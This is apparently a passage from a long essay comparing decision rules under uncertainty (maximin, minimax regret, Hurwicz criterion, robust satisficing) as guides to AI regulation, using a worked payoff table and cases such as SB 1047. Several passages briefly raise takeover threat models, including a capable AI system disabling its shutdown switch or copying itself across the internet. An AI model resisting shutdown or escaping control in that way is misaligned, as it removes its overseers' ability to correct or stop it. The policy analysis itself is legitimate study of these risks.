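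Some philosophers have defended a related view, that possible futures are either nearly worthless or nearly the best possible. If so, any future that avoided extinction would be about as good as any other, and gains above the minimum would hardly matter. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) reject this view in *Beyond existential risk*, arguing that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in, so futures in which humanity survives could differ greatly in value. This weakens the case for maximin, but it does not in itself make building AI more attractive, since AI could lock in a tyranny worse than a future without AI.

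### From the rule to a modest law

Tokson's essay replies to *AI Snake Oil*, which argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy and that states should not restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson answers that this principle would invalidate many existing laws, and that governments already act on climate change and pandemics without precise figures. He argues that when a technology poses a non-trivial risk of catastrophe and its costs and benefits are uncertain, policymakers should choose the policy with the best worst case. For AI, this means "meaningful regulation" now, instead of waiting for the risk to become easier to measure.

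He supports the argument with a survey in which, he says, a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a majority of respondents gave an answer that high on at most one wording of the question. The difference matters little for maximin, which requires only that the threat be realistic.

A second part of the essay is harder to reconcile with maximin. Tokson defends the experts' estimates by breaking extinction into steps. Someone must develop AI that surpasses humans, its goals must conflict with human interests, and it must then destroy or displace us. Precedents give some basis for estimating the probability of each step, and multiplying the estimates gives a probability of extinction. But a decision maker with a usable probability can compare expected values and doesn't need maximin. The method is more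 likely to produce a wide range. If each step has a probability of between 30% and 70%, the product is anywhere from about 3% to 34%. These figures are invented, but they show how his method could turn ignorance into ambiguity without producing one precise probability.

The gap between the rule and the bill Tokson endorses is larger. He calls California's SB 1047 "a small step in the right direction". Under the provisions that Druzin and colleagues quote, developers would have had to ensure, before training a large model, that they could shut it down completely. Before releasing it, they would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties, and take reasonable care to prevent it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, thirteen days after Tokson's essay appeared.

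In the worked table, such a law is a version of building AI. It would raise the worst payoff only if its safeguards worked in every realistic state. Druzin and colleagues explain that a shutdown switch might fail because a very capable system could disable it or spread copies of itself across the internet. The system could also become so embedded in power grids and finance that turning it off would be ruinous. If any of these cases is realistic, the worst payoff is 0 with or without the law, so maximin ranks building AI with the law and building it without the law equally, and prefers a ban to both.

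Tokson writes that regulation is justified if it "reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk", but maximin gives no credit for a reduction that leaves the catastrophe possible. Cutting the chance of extinction from 10% to 1% would greatly raise expected value, but the worst case would still be extinction. Arbel and colleagues face the same difficulty. They say their aim "is not to ban AI research and development" and ask whether regulation is worthwhile "on the margin", a question maximin is badly suited to answer.

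Their fuller proposal fits the rule better. It would require companies to get approval before developing a new system, with oversight of its design, training, testing and deployment. If regulators could always tell a safe system from an unsafe one in time, building would go ahead slowly in the first two states and stop in the third, for payoffs of 80, 80 and 30. Licensing would then dominate a ban, although maximin alone would rank them equally because both have a worst payoff of 30. If regulators could mistakenly approve an unsafe system, the worst payoff would fall back to 0. A regulator who followed maximin would therefore have to refuse every dangerous application until the tests were reliable, which is far more than SB 1047 would have required.

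Maximin thus supports Tokson's case less than he suggests. A modest law gives up very little, so it satisfies Rawls's condition of small gains, but it does not rule out the worst outcome. A ban does, at least in the table, but it gives up a great deal. Supporters of a modest law can defend it more simply, without appealing to the worst case. If it gives up little and removes even a small part of a plausible extinction risk, it is worth having at almost any probability of extinction they would accept.

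### Rules for particular uses

Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, starts from the same uncertainty and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024) criticizes risk management, the method behind most current AI regulation in the European Union and the United States. Risk management assumes that regulators can identify harms in advance. Howell argues that generative AI adapts continually and operates inside complicated human systems, so it will cause some harms that nobody has foreseen and no prior assessment can prevent. Howell recommends rules for specific uses, redress after harm occurs, and insurance.

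This argument is a good one for most harms. A government that tried to secure the best worst case for every chatbot and medical program would learn very little about which ones are useful, and a person harmed by a faulty program can receive compensation. But the argument assumes that people can recover from the harm. After human extinction, there would be nobody to compensate and no insurer to pay. Insurers also need some estimate of likelihood to set a price, so insurance is least available where uncertainty is greatest.

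Even for lesser harms, Arbel and colleagues object to regulating only particular uses of AI. Courts are slow, it may be hard to trace an injury to whoever caused it, and penalties may be too small to deter. Some mistakes also occur before anyone uses a system. In one training run, OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of the objective, so the model learned to maximise human disapproval. Arbel and colleagues think regulators should treat an error like that as a major accident.

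The choice between Howell and Tokson depends mainly on whether an unrecoverable catastrophe is realistic. Howell's approach allows regulators to learn from mistakes, but they may not get the chance if such a catastrophe is realistic.

### Precaution in international law and at different scales

Recent work on AI invokes the precautionary principle more often than maximin. Druzin and colleagues argue that states have a legal duty to regulate AI's extinction risk. They begin with the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. They argue that the principle now extends to health and dangerous technologies, and that experts' alarm about AI is enough to trigger it. They warn that waiting for proof could be fatal, quoting Vanuatu's ambassador, who told climate negotiators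 in 1991, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

The law is less settled than their conclusion suggests. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. Scholars also disagree about whether the principle requires states to act or merely permits them to. On the permissive reading, its main effect is to protect states from trade-law challenges when they restrict AI.

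The reading of the precautionary approach closest to maximin would reverse the burden of proof, so that nobody could sell an AI system without first proving it safe. Druzin and colleagues find this logical for AI developers, who know most about their products, but they accept that it lacks sufficient international support. In a 2010 judgment on a dispute over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice declined to read a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof. If nobody could prove a superintelligent system safe, a reversed burden would in effect ban it. The ordinary reading calls only for cost-effective measures, so a government following it would choose the cheapest means to its goal but would have no guidance on how much safety to aim for.

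In a comment in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh shows that the principle can also give different answers about the same technology, depending on how many decisions a government considers together. The version she uses forbids policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. A single new AI model may add very little risk and a lot of value, so the principle would probably favour releasing it. But if each of 200 releases independently added a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 18%. The principle would then probably recommend caution about the whole series, even though no single release would be the one that made the total risk too high. She doubts that politicians will take the longer view, given how they have handled climate change.

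Maximin ignores likelihood, but it still faces this problem because of the realism requirement. A regulator may reasonably consider extinction an unrealistic result of one product launch but a realistic result of twenty years of launches.

Precaution can support opposing policies, depending on which worst case it guards against. Writers concerned with AI welfare use it to argue for protecting systems that might be conscious. *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) uses it to argue that human interests should come first while the question remains open. Sunstein made a similar complaint in *Laws of Fear*, writing that a strict precautionary principle threatens to forbid "regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Maximin at least avoids that paralysis, because it compares the worst cases of all the options, including doing nothing.

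### Sunstein's four objections

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin under ignorance, which he lists in ascending order of force.

The weakest objection is that the rule is trivial, since nobody needs a theory to see that a government should remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe if it can do so for $1. Sunstein replies that real disputes are rarely like this, because removing the danger is usually expensive, as it would be to keep everyone at home to try to eliminate the worst case of a pandemic. But this reply creates a difficulty for maximin, because Rawls's conditions support the rule only when precaution costs little. Extending it to expensive precautions requires dropping the condition that the forgone gains are small, and Sunstein thinks it is far from obvious that regulators should do so.

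Economists have also objected that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion. Richard Musgrave argued against Rawls that people might well accept a lower guaranteed minimum in return for larger gains. Sunstein illustrates the objection with a choice between a certain bad outcome and a 99.9999% chance of great wealth that carries a tiny chance of something terrible. Maximin picks the certain bad outcome, which would be absurd. Sunstein answers that the example relies on probabilities, which a decision maker under ignorance does not have. He concedes that the objection has force when she knows the probability lies within a low range, such as 0.02% to 0.05%.

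His answer does not remove all of the discomfort. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to permit a technology that could bring net benefits of up to $2 billion a year or net losses of up to $10 million. Maximin requires a ban, but Sunstein thinks she might reasonably refuse to follow the rule if a $10 million loss is not very serious. The example involves no probabilities, and the rule seems too strict because it ignores the size of the benefits she would give up.

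Savage and Friedman denied that uncertainty exists, and the charge that maximin implies infinite risk aversion depends on that denial. If every choice reveals a probability, a maximin chooser must be treating the worst case as nearly certain. Sunstein replies, as the previous section explained, that choices do not reveal objective probabilities.

Sunstein gives most weight to the objection that pure uncertainty is rare. Where regulators can narrow the range of probabilities, maximin is the wrong tool. An official who knew that "unsafe however built" had a probability of at most 5%, and that building slowly would succeed otherwise, could expect a payoff of at least 76 from building slowly. Maximin would still select a ban worth 30, which she would have no good reason to choose. Whether AI is one of the rare exceptions Sunstein allows depends on whether anybody can defend an upper limit like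 5%, which the experts' disagreement makes difficult at present.

A compromise would guarantee a minimum and then aim for the highest average. Sunstein cites experiments by the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, in which most people preferred this way of distributing goods to both Rawls's principle and a simple average. In the worked table, the choice depends on the minimum required. Any minimum from 1 to 30 leaves only the ban, while a minimum of 0 leaves all three options and, with equal probabilities, favours building slowly.

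Sunstein makes his most practical point by imagining a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and as many hazards that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, with probabilities of up to 90%. The society can remove each one at a high cost. Under maximin, it spends its money on the possible catastrophes, and removing even one may leave nothing for the others. If removing each hazard cost as much as Jones would spend on AI safety in his main case, removing six would take almost the whole economy.

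The rule also gives strange advice if one of the catastrophes cannot be prevented. Every plan then has the same worst case, so maximin gives no reason to prevent the others. A ban on AI has the same problem, because its worst payoff would also be 0 if extinction could still happen another way.

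## Minimax regret and robust planning

Maximin cannot rank the AI policies if humanity might die out from some other cause, because every policy's worst payoff is then 0. *Minimax regret* avoids this problem by comparing the options within each state before looking for the worst case. The *regret* of an option in a given state is the best payoff available in that state minus the option's own payoff. In a state where every option ends in extinction, every regret is 0, so the state does not affect the choice.

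The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the earlier notation, the regret of option c in state s is max w(d, s) − w(c, s), where d ranges over the available options. Savage published the rule in 1951, though *Structural models for policy-making* (Eisenhauer, Gabler and colleagues, 2022) also credits the economist Jürg Niehans for work from 1948.

In the worked table, the best payoffs in the three states are 100, 80 and 30. Subtracting each option's payoffs from these gives its regrets.

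| Option | Safe by default | Safe only if built slowly | Unsafe however built | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build fast | 0 | 80 | 30 | 80 |
| Build slowly | 20 | 0 | 30 | **30** |
| Ban | 70 | 50 | 0 | 70 |

Minimax regret therefore favours building slowly, whereas maximin favoured a ban. Splitting "unsafe however built" into four identical columns changes neither rule's recommendation.

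Extinction brings a regret of only 30, compared with 70 for banning a safe technology, because the ban's score is low. If AI is unsafe however people build it, the best available future is the ban, worth 30, so extinction loses only 30 points. For any ban worth between 20 and 80, the largest regret of building slowly equals the ban's value, and the largest regret of banning is 100 minus that value. The minimax regret recommendation therefore changes from building slowly to a ban once the ban is worth more than 50, as it is on Jones's figures for a risk aversion of 2.

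### How regret differs from maximin

The two rules agree only in special cases, and Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, explains why with a choice between two medical treatments. Researchers know only that the average benefit of treatment A lies between L_A and U_A, and that of treatment B between L_B and U_B. Maximin selects the treatment with the higher lower limit. A doctor who picks A will regret it most if A's average benefit is L_A and B's would have been U_B, a loss of U_B − L_A. For B, the maximum loss is U_A − L_B. Minimax regret selects the treatment with the smaller maximum loss, which is the one whose range has the higher midpoint.

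Suppose treatment A would cure between 40 and 60 of every 100 patients, and treatment B between 30 and 90. Maximin selects A, because 40 is more than 30. Minimax regret selects B, because B could cure at most 30 fewer patients than A, while A could cure up to 50 fewer than B.

Maximin and minimax regret can disagree about two policies that are equally good at the best estimate of an unknown quantity. In an example from Eisenhauer and colleagues, both policies are worth about 20 at that estimate. Across the quantity's plausible range, the value of the first rises from about 6 to 69, and the value of the second falls from about 24 to 16. Maximin selects the second policy. Minimax regret selects the first, which could fall short of the other by at most 18, while the second could fall short by as much as 52.

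Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, compared the rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost at random between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst cost (maximin) led to an average cost of 0.343, and minimax regret to 0.329. This advantage of about 4% is modest, and random costs rarely include a catastrophe far worse than the other outcomes, which is the situation for which people recommend maximin.

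### How unchosen options affect the choice

Regret is measured against the best available payoff, so it depends on which options are available. If building slowly were impossible, the best payoffs in the three states would be 100, 30 and 30. The largest regret of building fast would fall from 80 to 30, and a ban's would stay at 70. Building fast would then rank first, although it ranked last when all three options were available.

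Adding an option can also change the result. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme to build refuges and develop science that does not rely on AI. Its payoffs, invented like the rest of the table, would be 20 in the first two states and 85 if AI is unsafe however people build it. The best payoff in the right-hand column rises from 30 to 85, so both ways of building AI now have a regret of 85 there.

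| Option | Largest regret, original options | Largest regret without "build slowly" | Largest regret with the crash programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build fast | 80 | **30** | 85 |
| Build slowly | **30** | not available | 85 |
| Ban | 70 | 70 | **70** |
| Crash programme | not available | not available | 80 |

Adding the crash programme changes the recommendation from building slowly to a ban, even though nobody chooses the programme and the payoffs of the other options stay the same.

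The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret on these grounds in 1954. If someone prefers soup to salad, learning that the restaurant also serves fish might lead her to order fish, but should not lead her to order salad. Decision theorists call this condition the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

Anderson and Zachary show how badly the rule can violate this condition. Adding a suitable new option can make the rule choose any option that is uniquely best in at least one scenario. Every option in the worked table qualifies, but making the rule choose building fast would require a new option worth more than 100 in some state, which the scale does not allow. They also give an example with three possible projects, X, Y and Z. When all three are available, the planner should carry out only Y. If Z is unavailable, she should carry out both X and Y, even though she would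 not have carried out Z anyway. A firm could exploit this by proposing a project that it does not expect anyone to accept.

Minimax regret can even produce cyclic preferences. Suppose option A yields 30, 20 and 0 in three states, option B yields 0, 30 and 20, and option C yields 20, 0 and 30. When the options are compared in pairs, minimax regret ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, which violates one of Savage's conditions for consistent preferences.

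Defenders can reply that the violations occur only when a new option improves on the best available payoff in some state. The economist Jörg Stoye has derived minimax regret from eight axioms, two of which are weaker versions of Chernoff's condition. One of the two requires that adding an option not change the choice among the old ones if, in every state, some old option does at least as well. A crash programme paying 20, 20 and 25 would therefore not affect the choice.

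Minimax regret can also be defended on the grounds that how bad a choice is depends on what the decision maker gives up. Once refuges could secure a future worth 85, building a dangerous AI gives up more than it did before. This is a good reason to take the refuges seriously, but a poor reason to prefer a ban to building slowly, because a ban does not build the refuges either. Chernoff's objection therefore still counts against minimax regret when the added option offers something that neither of the original options provides.

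The objection is also hard to avoid by modifying the rule. Anderson and Zachary prove that when there are at least three options, any continuous rule for combining regrets that respects the independence condition is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. A decision maker who uses regret without probabilities therefore has to accept some dependence on the menu.

This makes arguments about feasibility especially important for AI policy. Amodei calls a pause infeasible, but removing the ban from the original table does not change the choice, because building slowly still has a lower maximum regret than building fast (20 against 80). However, if competition between companies or countries made building slowly impossible, minimax regret would favour building fast over a ban. An official who wanted to build fast would therefore gain by persuading her colleagues that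 slowing down is impossible.

### Dividing the choice

A planner who can give different patients different treatments could, in the example above, give treatment B to 62.5% of patients and A to the rest. If B turned out to cure 50 more patients in every 100, giving A to 37.5% would lose 18.75 cures per 100 patients. If A turned out to cure 30 more, giving B to 62.5% would lose the same number. Giving everyone B risks losing 30.

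Manski derives a general formula in which the share of patients who get B is (U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)], where U_B − L_A is the largest possible loss from choosing A and U_A − L_B is the largest possible loss from choosing B. Everyone else gets A. Splitting the patients guarantees that some of them get the worse treatment but ensures that not all of them do. Under maximin, everyone in this example would get A, because A's lower limit is higher.

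Regret can be calculated the same way for a lottery over AI policies. Suppose a government builds fast with probability 20%, builds slowly with probability 62.5% and bans AI with probability 17.5%. The lottery's expected payoffs in the three states are 75.25, 55.25 and 5.25, each 24.75 below the best available in that state. Its maximum regret is therefore 24.75, which is lower than the 30 for building slowly for certain.

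In the clinic, a bad treatment harms only the patients who receive it, but a lottery over AI policies would commit the whole world to one policy. One time in five, that policy would be building fast, the option with the largest regret. The figure of 24.75 is an average over many draws, and humanity would draw only once. A voter might reasonably ask why officials left such a decision to chance, and expected regret would be a weak justification.

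An actual division, with some countries building AI fast while others go slowly or ban it, would not help either. Manski assumes that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else's outcome, which is often reasonable in medicine. But an uncontrolled superintelligence would also affect countries that had banned AI. If AI is safe only when built slowly, one country building fast would be enough to cause extinction everywhere, so a divided world would have a regret of 80 in that state, the same as if every country built fast.

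Diversification makes more sense for decisions whose effects stay separate. A government can fund several approaches to safety research at once, and hospitals can try different medical AI programs. In both cases, diversifying also produces evidence about which approach works.

### Least worst regret in electricity planning

Researchers have proposed minimax regret, sometimes called *least worst regret*, for flood defences, waste management and the siting of facilities. In Britain, National Grid ESO, then the electricity system operator, used it to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for a coming winter. With too little capacity, some homes and businesses would lose power, and the operator put the cost of this at £17,000 for each megawatt-hour not supplied. Each extra megawatt of capacity cost £49,000.

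A public body's decisions can make or ruin private firms, and using minimax regret makes it harder to accuse officials of favouritism, because the procedure is fixed and uses no contested probabilities. Regret also cancels out costs that the decision does not affect. For example, a planner using maximin would have to estimate how much Britain will spend on hydrogen heating before deciding how many power stations to build, while a planner using minimax regret could leave that spending out.

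The operator's 2015 report considered five main scenarios for the winter of 2019–20 and 14 variations on them, such as a harsher winter. Minimax regret gave a recommendation of 47.8 gigawatts. Anderson and Zachary show that only two of the 19 scenarios determined this figure, both extreme cases among the 14 variations. Replacing the other 17 with any less extreme scenarios would not have changed the answer. They also prove that, under fairly general conditions, two scenarios are enough to determine the answer when planners are choosing a single quantity. Using minimax regret had therefore largely replaced an arbitrary choice of probabilities with an arbitrary choice of extreme scenarios.

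After they presented this analysis, the operator tested in its 2017 report how much the recommendation depended on the choice of scenarios, and the recommendation held up. But in 2021 the government's panel of technical experts was still concerned about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were. As one remedy, Anderson and Zachary suggest declaring some scenarios less likely than others, without giving exact probabilities, so that more scenarios affect the result.

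The worked table is just as sensitive to which states it includes. Trump's argument about China suggests a fourth state, in which AI is safe but a hostile government will build it first unless others build fast. Suppose an official scores this state at 100 for building fast and 10 for each of the other options. The largest regrets become 80 for building fast and 90 for both building slowly and a ban, so the rule selects building fast. It would do so even if she thought the new state very unlikely, because minimax regret ignores likelihood. Like maximin, the rule needs some test of which states are realistic, and the choice of test can determine which policy it recommends.

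### Regret and the speed of decarbonisation

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the rule to climate policy on a much larger scale. The unknown state is which model of the climate and the economy is correct. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues combined published projections of population and growth, climate models, estimates of economic damage and assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions into 100 different models. They calculated the best policy under each model, then tested each of these policies under all 100 models. A policy's regret under a given model was the difference between its result and that of the best policy for that model.

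The policy with the smallest maximum regret reaches full decarbonisation in 2050. About 80% of the candidates take longer, and 30% finish only after 2100. Under the minimax regret policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C and never exceeds 2.6°C across the 100 models. Across all the candidates, it averages 2.6°C and can reach 5°C. A policy that treats every model as equally likely and maximises expected welfare decarbonises nearly thirty years later.

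This result arises because emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon causes on average four times as much regret as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as high. The worst cases come from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth. Researchers disagree about whether it does, but minimax regret guards against the possibility.

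Some of the gap between the minimax regret and equal-probability policies may come from how Rennels and colleagues constructed them, not from an aversion to regret. Their candidate with the lowest *average* regret also decarbonises in 2050. But as Anderson and Zachary point out, minimising expected regret is mathematically the same as minimising expected cost. With equal weights on the models, this candidate should therefore resemble the equal-probability policy, not decarbonise nearly thirty years earlier. One difference is that the researchers picked it from their 100 candidates and optimised the equal-probability policy separately.

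The study includes a much wider range of estimates for climate damage than for the cost of cutting emissions, because few usable cost estimates exist. When the extremes determine the answer, leaving out pessimistic cost estimates makes rapid cuts look safer. The study's policies also never change as people learn more, although a later government could speed up or slow down the cuts.

In the climate study, minimax regret is more cautious than averaging. In the worked table, it recommends the same option as assigning equal probabilities and is less cautious than maximin. The rule has no built-in preference for precaution, and its recommendation depends on which mistake is worse. Climate researchers could at least estimate that from models grounded in physics and economic data, but no comparable models exist for advanced AI.

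### Acceptable results in most scenarios

Ranking policies by regret is one technique in *robust decision making*, an approach to long-term planning that researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed. Analysts test each policy in many simulated futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and revise it to cope with them. Rennels and colleagues favour the approach partly because it keeps the results for each future separate, whereas an average would hide which uncertainties matter most.

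A related rule, *robust satisficing*, is to choose the option that gives an acceptable result in the most scenarios. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling for something good enough. In the worked table, the choice depends on the lowest payoff the decision maker finds acceptable.

| Lowest acceptable payoff | Build fast | Build slowly | Ban | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
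| 30 | 1 state of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Ban |
| 50 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Build slowly |
| 90 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Build fast |

This rule requires less information than minimax regret, since the decision maker only needs to sort outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It is also less sensitive to which options are available, because whether an option's outcome is acceptable does not depend on the other options. For example, adding the crash programme changes none of the entries in the table.

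The main weakness of counting the states in which a policy is acceptable is that it ignores how far an unacceptable result falls short. With a minimum of 50, a ban worth 30 counts as no better than extinction. Few people would agree, even among those who would be deeply disappointed by a future without advanced AI. Counting states also brings back the difficulty with equal probabilities, because the ranking depends on how the states are divided. With the same minimum, building slowly is acceptable in two states out of three and the crash programme in one. If the decision maker splits "unsafe however built" into four states, the programme is acceptable in four states out of six and building slowly in only two.

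Some analysts have proposed using robust decision making for AI governance. They would simulate how companies, governments and users behave under many assumptions about technical progress and public reactions, then search for policies that succeed in most of the simulations. This could reveal which assumptions a policy depends on and what to monitor. It would not show how likely the policy is to work in reality, because nobody has data to calibrate a model of a world with superintelligent systems, and the share of simulations in which a policy succeeds depends on which ones the analysts run.

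The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour robustness, though they don't use simulations. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that governments should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the main assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They recommend *resilience*, or preparing society to absorb and recover from harms that nobody can predict, for example through stronger cyber defences, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They oppose trying to confine powerful AI to a few companies, partly because this would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those companies failed.

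In the worked table, resilience would raise the payoff of building AI in the states where it goes wrong. If better defences raised the payoff of building slowly in the right-hand column from 0 to 10, that option's largest regret would fall from 30 to 20. Many of these measures are cheap and would be useful under any of the three options, so they are worth adopting whichever rule a government follows.

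Resilience is enough on its own only if there is something left to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. If they are right, extinction is not a realistic state and resilience may be all that governments need. If an AI system could defeat every defence at once, the right-hand column would still contain zeros, and governments would still have to choose between building and banning.

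### Two ways for a regulator to be wrong

A regulator deciding whether to allow an AI product can err by blocking a harmless one, which loses its benefits, or by allowing a harmful one. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) uses these two errors to compare the rival approaches to regulation named in its title. The innovation principle, which an industry group has promoted in the European Union since 2013, asks regulators to assess how their rules affect innovation. Kaivanto argues that the mild forms of the two principles are compatible, because both amount to counting all the losses from each error. The strong forms are incompatible, because each treats one kind of error as so bad that nothing can outweigh it.

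Kaivanto measures the loss from each error relative to the correct decision in the same state. This is a regret, though he doesn't call it one. He multiplies each regret by the probability of its state, then divides the expected regret of wrongly blocking the product by that of wrongly allowing it. If this ratio is very low, the regulator should block the product immediately. If it is very high, she should allow it immediately. In between, she should wait, monitor the product and act on the test results. This middle range widens as the tests get better at distinguishing harmful products from harmless ones.

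In the worked table, if the regulator is choosing only between a ban and building slowly, wrongly banning AI loses 50 points and wrongly building it loses 30. If tests could reveal nothing, she should ban AI whenever the ratio is below 1, which happens when the probability of "unsafe however built" is above 62.5%. Expected value gave the same threshold earlier. Kaivanto's method therefore needs probabilities. Without them, the regulator has only the two regrets, 50 and 30, and minimax regret favours building slowly.

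The model also helps explain polarisation. People who do not trust scientists will behave as if the tests reveal nothing, so the middle range disappears for them. Those who fear AI more will then demand that regulators stop it, and those who value it more will demand an end to all restrictions.

Standard statistical practice does not weigh the two errors by the losses they cause. According to Manski, medical trials usually allow a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a new treatment differs from the old one, and a 10% to 20% chance of missing a real difference, however much is at stake. He would instead judge a procedure by its regret, which is the probability of each error multiplied by the loss it causes. A regulator who used the conventional thresholds, and restricted AI only after tests had shown it to be harmful, would accept a chance of missing a real danger two to four times as large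 as the chance of a false alarm. That might be sensible for a spelling checker but would be hard to defend for a system that could cause mass casualties.

Kaivanto's main example of the middle course is the regulatory sandbox, in which firms test new products on a limited scale under supervision. By 2024, 142 sandboxes were operating worldwide. Small-scale testing limits the harm from wrongly allowing a product, and the regulator learns about both kinds of cost before making a final decision.

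He doubts that this would work for general-purpose AI models. People can use them for almost anything, and they can spread across borders and run on private computers, so nobody can list all the ways they might cause harm or estimate how bad each error would be. He also concedes that interest groups would dispute every number in his model. The model is therefore better suited to regulating an AI medical device than to deciding whether to build superintelligence.

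One loss that Kaivanto counts does apply to that larger decision. If better tests are on the way, allowing a harmful technology now removes the chance to decide later with more information. A government that bans AI today can still permit it in twenty years, but nobody can reverse an extinction. If being able to lift the ban later raised the ban's value in the worked table from 30 to more than 50, minimax regret would favour a ban.

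## The Hurwicz criterion and degrees of optimism

Maximin and minimax regret both guard against the worst case, one measured in payoffs and the other in regret. The *Hurwicz criterion* also gives credit for the best case. The Polish-American economist Leonid Hurwicz, who later shared a Nobel prize for other work, proposed it in 1951 for decisions where the evidence is too sparse to support probabilities. The decision maker picks an *optimism weight*, α, between 0 and 1, and scores each option as

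α × (best payoff) + (1 − α) × (worst payoff).

She then chooses the option with the highest score. A weight of 0 gives maximin, and a weight of 1 gives *maximax*, which chooses the option whose best payoff is highest. Some papers, such as *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013), attach the weight to the worst payoff instead, so a weight of 1 gives maximin.

A small amount of optimism removes some of maximin's strangest advice. Maximin required Sunstein's regulator to ban a technology that might bring $2 billion a year because it might also lose $10 million. Under the Hurwicz criterion, she would permit it at any optimism weight above about 0.5%.

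### Why building slowly never wins

In the worked table, building fast scores 100α, building slowly scores 80α, and a ban scores 30 at every weight.

| Optimism weight | Build fast | Build slowly | Ban | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (maximin) | 0 | 0 | 30 | Ban |
| 0.2 | 20 | 16 | 30 | Ban |
| 0.3 | 30 | 24 | 30 | Build fast or ban |
| 0.5 | 50 | 40 | 30 | Build fast |
| 1 (maximax) | 100 | 80 | 30 | Build fast |

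As a decision maker becomes more optimistic, their preferred option changes directly from a ban to building fast. Building slowly becomes better than a ban at an optimism weight of 0.375, but building fast is already better than both at that weight. The weight at which the decision maker switches depends on the value of a ban. On Jones's figures, it would be 0.93 for a society with a risk aversion of 2 and only wealth to gain, and about 0.07 for one with a risk aversion close to 1.

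Building slowly loses because the score ignores the middle column, where building slowly yields 80 and building fast ends in extinction. Doing better there would not help. Suppose there were a hundred states, and building slowly yielded 99 in all but one of them and 0 in the other, while building fast yielded 100 in one state and 0 in the rest. Building fast would still score higher at every weight above 0.

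### The Arrow and Hurwicz theorem

A different formula for combining the best and worst payoffs would not rescue building slowly. In *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (1972), Hurwicz and the economist Kenneth Arrow asked what any rule must look like if the decision maker has no information that singles out one state from another. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, restates their conditions, which are roughly these:

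- Adding or removing other options does not change how two options compare.
- Only the payoffs matter, and not which state is called by which name.
- Splitting a state into duplicates, in which every option pays what it paid before, changes nothing.
- If an option is among the best, so is any available option that does at least as well in every state.

Arrow and Hurwicz proved that a rule meets all of these conditions only if it ranks options by their best and worst payoffs alone.

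Richard Pettigrew gives a short version of the proof in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), using the numbers in the worked table. Suppose there are two states, and one option yields (80, 0) while another yields (0, 80). They rank equally because they differ only in the names of the states. If the first state is split into two duplicates, the options become (80, 80, 0) and (0, 0, 80), which must still rank equally. Renaming the states turns the second option into (80, 0, 0), so an option that succeeds in two states ranks no higher than one that succeeds in a single state.

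Building slowly has payoffs (80, 80, 0). Building fast has payoffs (100, 0, 0), which are at least as good as (80, 0, 0) in every state. Any rule that meets the four conditions must therefore rank building fast at least as high as building slowly.

The theorem allows rules other than Hurwicz's weighted average, such as one whose weight changes as the gap between the best and worst payoffs grows. Maskin notes that the theorem holds even when payoffs only rank outcomes, whereas the weighted average needs cardinal payoffs. John Milnor derived the average in 1954 by adding further conditions, including that rescaling all the payoffs should not affect the choice.

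Milnor also found a condition that separates maximin from the rest of the family. If two options are equally good, a third that pays halfway between them in every state should not rank below them. Take two options that pay (0, 0, 100) and (0, 100, 0), and a hedge that pays (0, 50, 50). With any weight above 0 on the best payoff, the hedge scores below both because its best payoff is lower, while maximin ranks all three equally.

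Woodward and Bishop (1997) applied the theorem to climate policy in *How to Decide When Experts Disagree*. They argued that a policymaker whose experts hold widely divergent beliefs may be close to pure uncertainty, and should then focus on the extremes of expert opinion instead of the midpoint. If AI policy were made this way, the decision would depend only on the most hopeful and most alarmed forecasters, however many others fell between them, so whoever chose the panel would in effect choose the policy.

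### The condition to reject

Each rule that favoured building slowly in earlier comparisons breaks one of the four conditions. Minimax regret's ranking of two options can depend on which other options are available. The rankings given by equal probabilities and leximin can change when one state is split into two.

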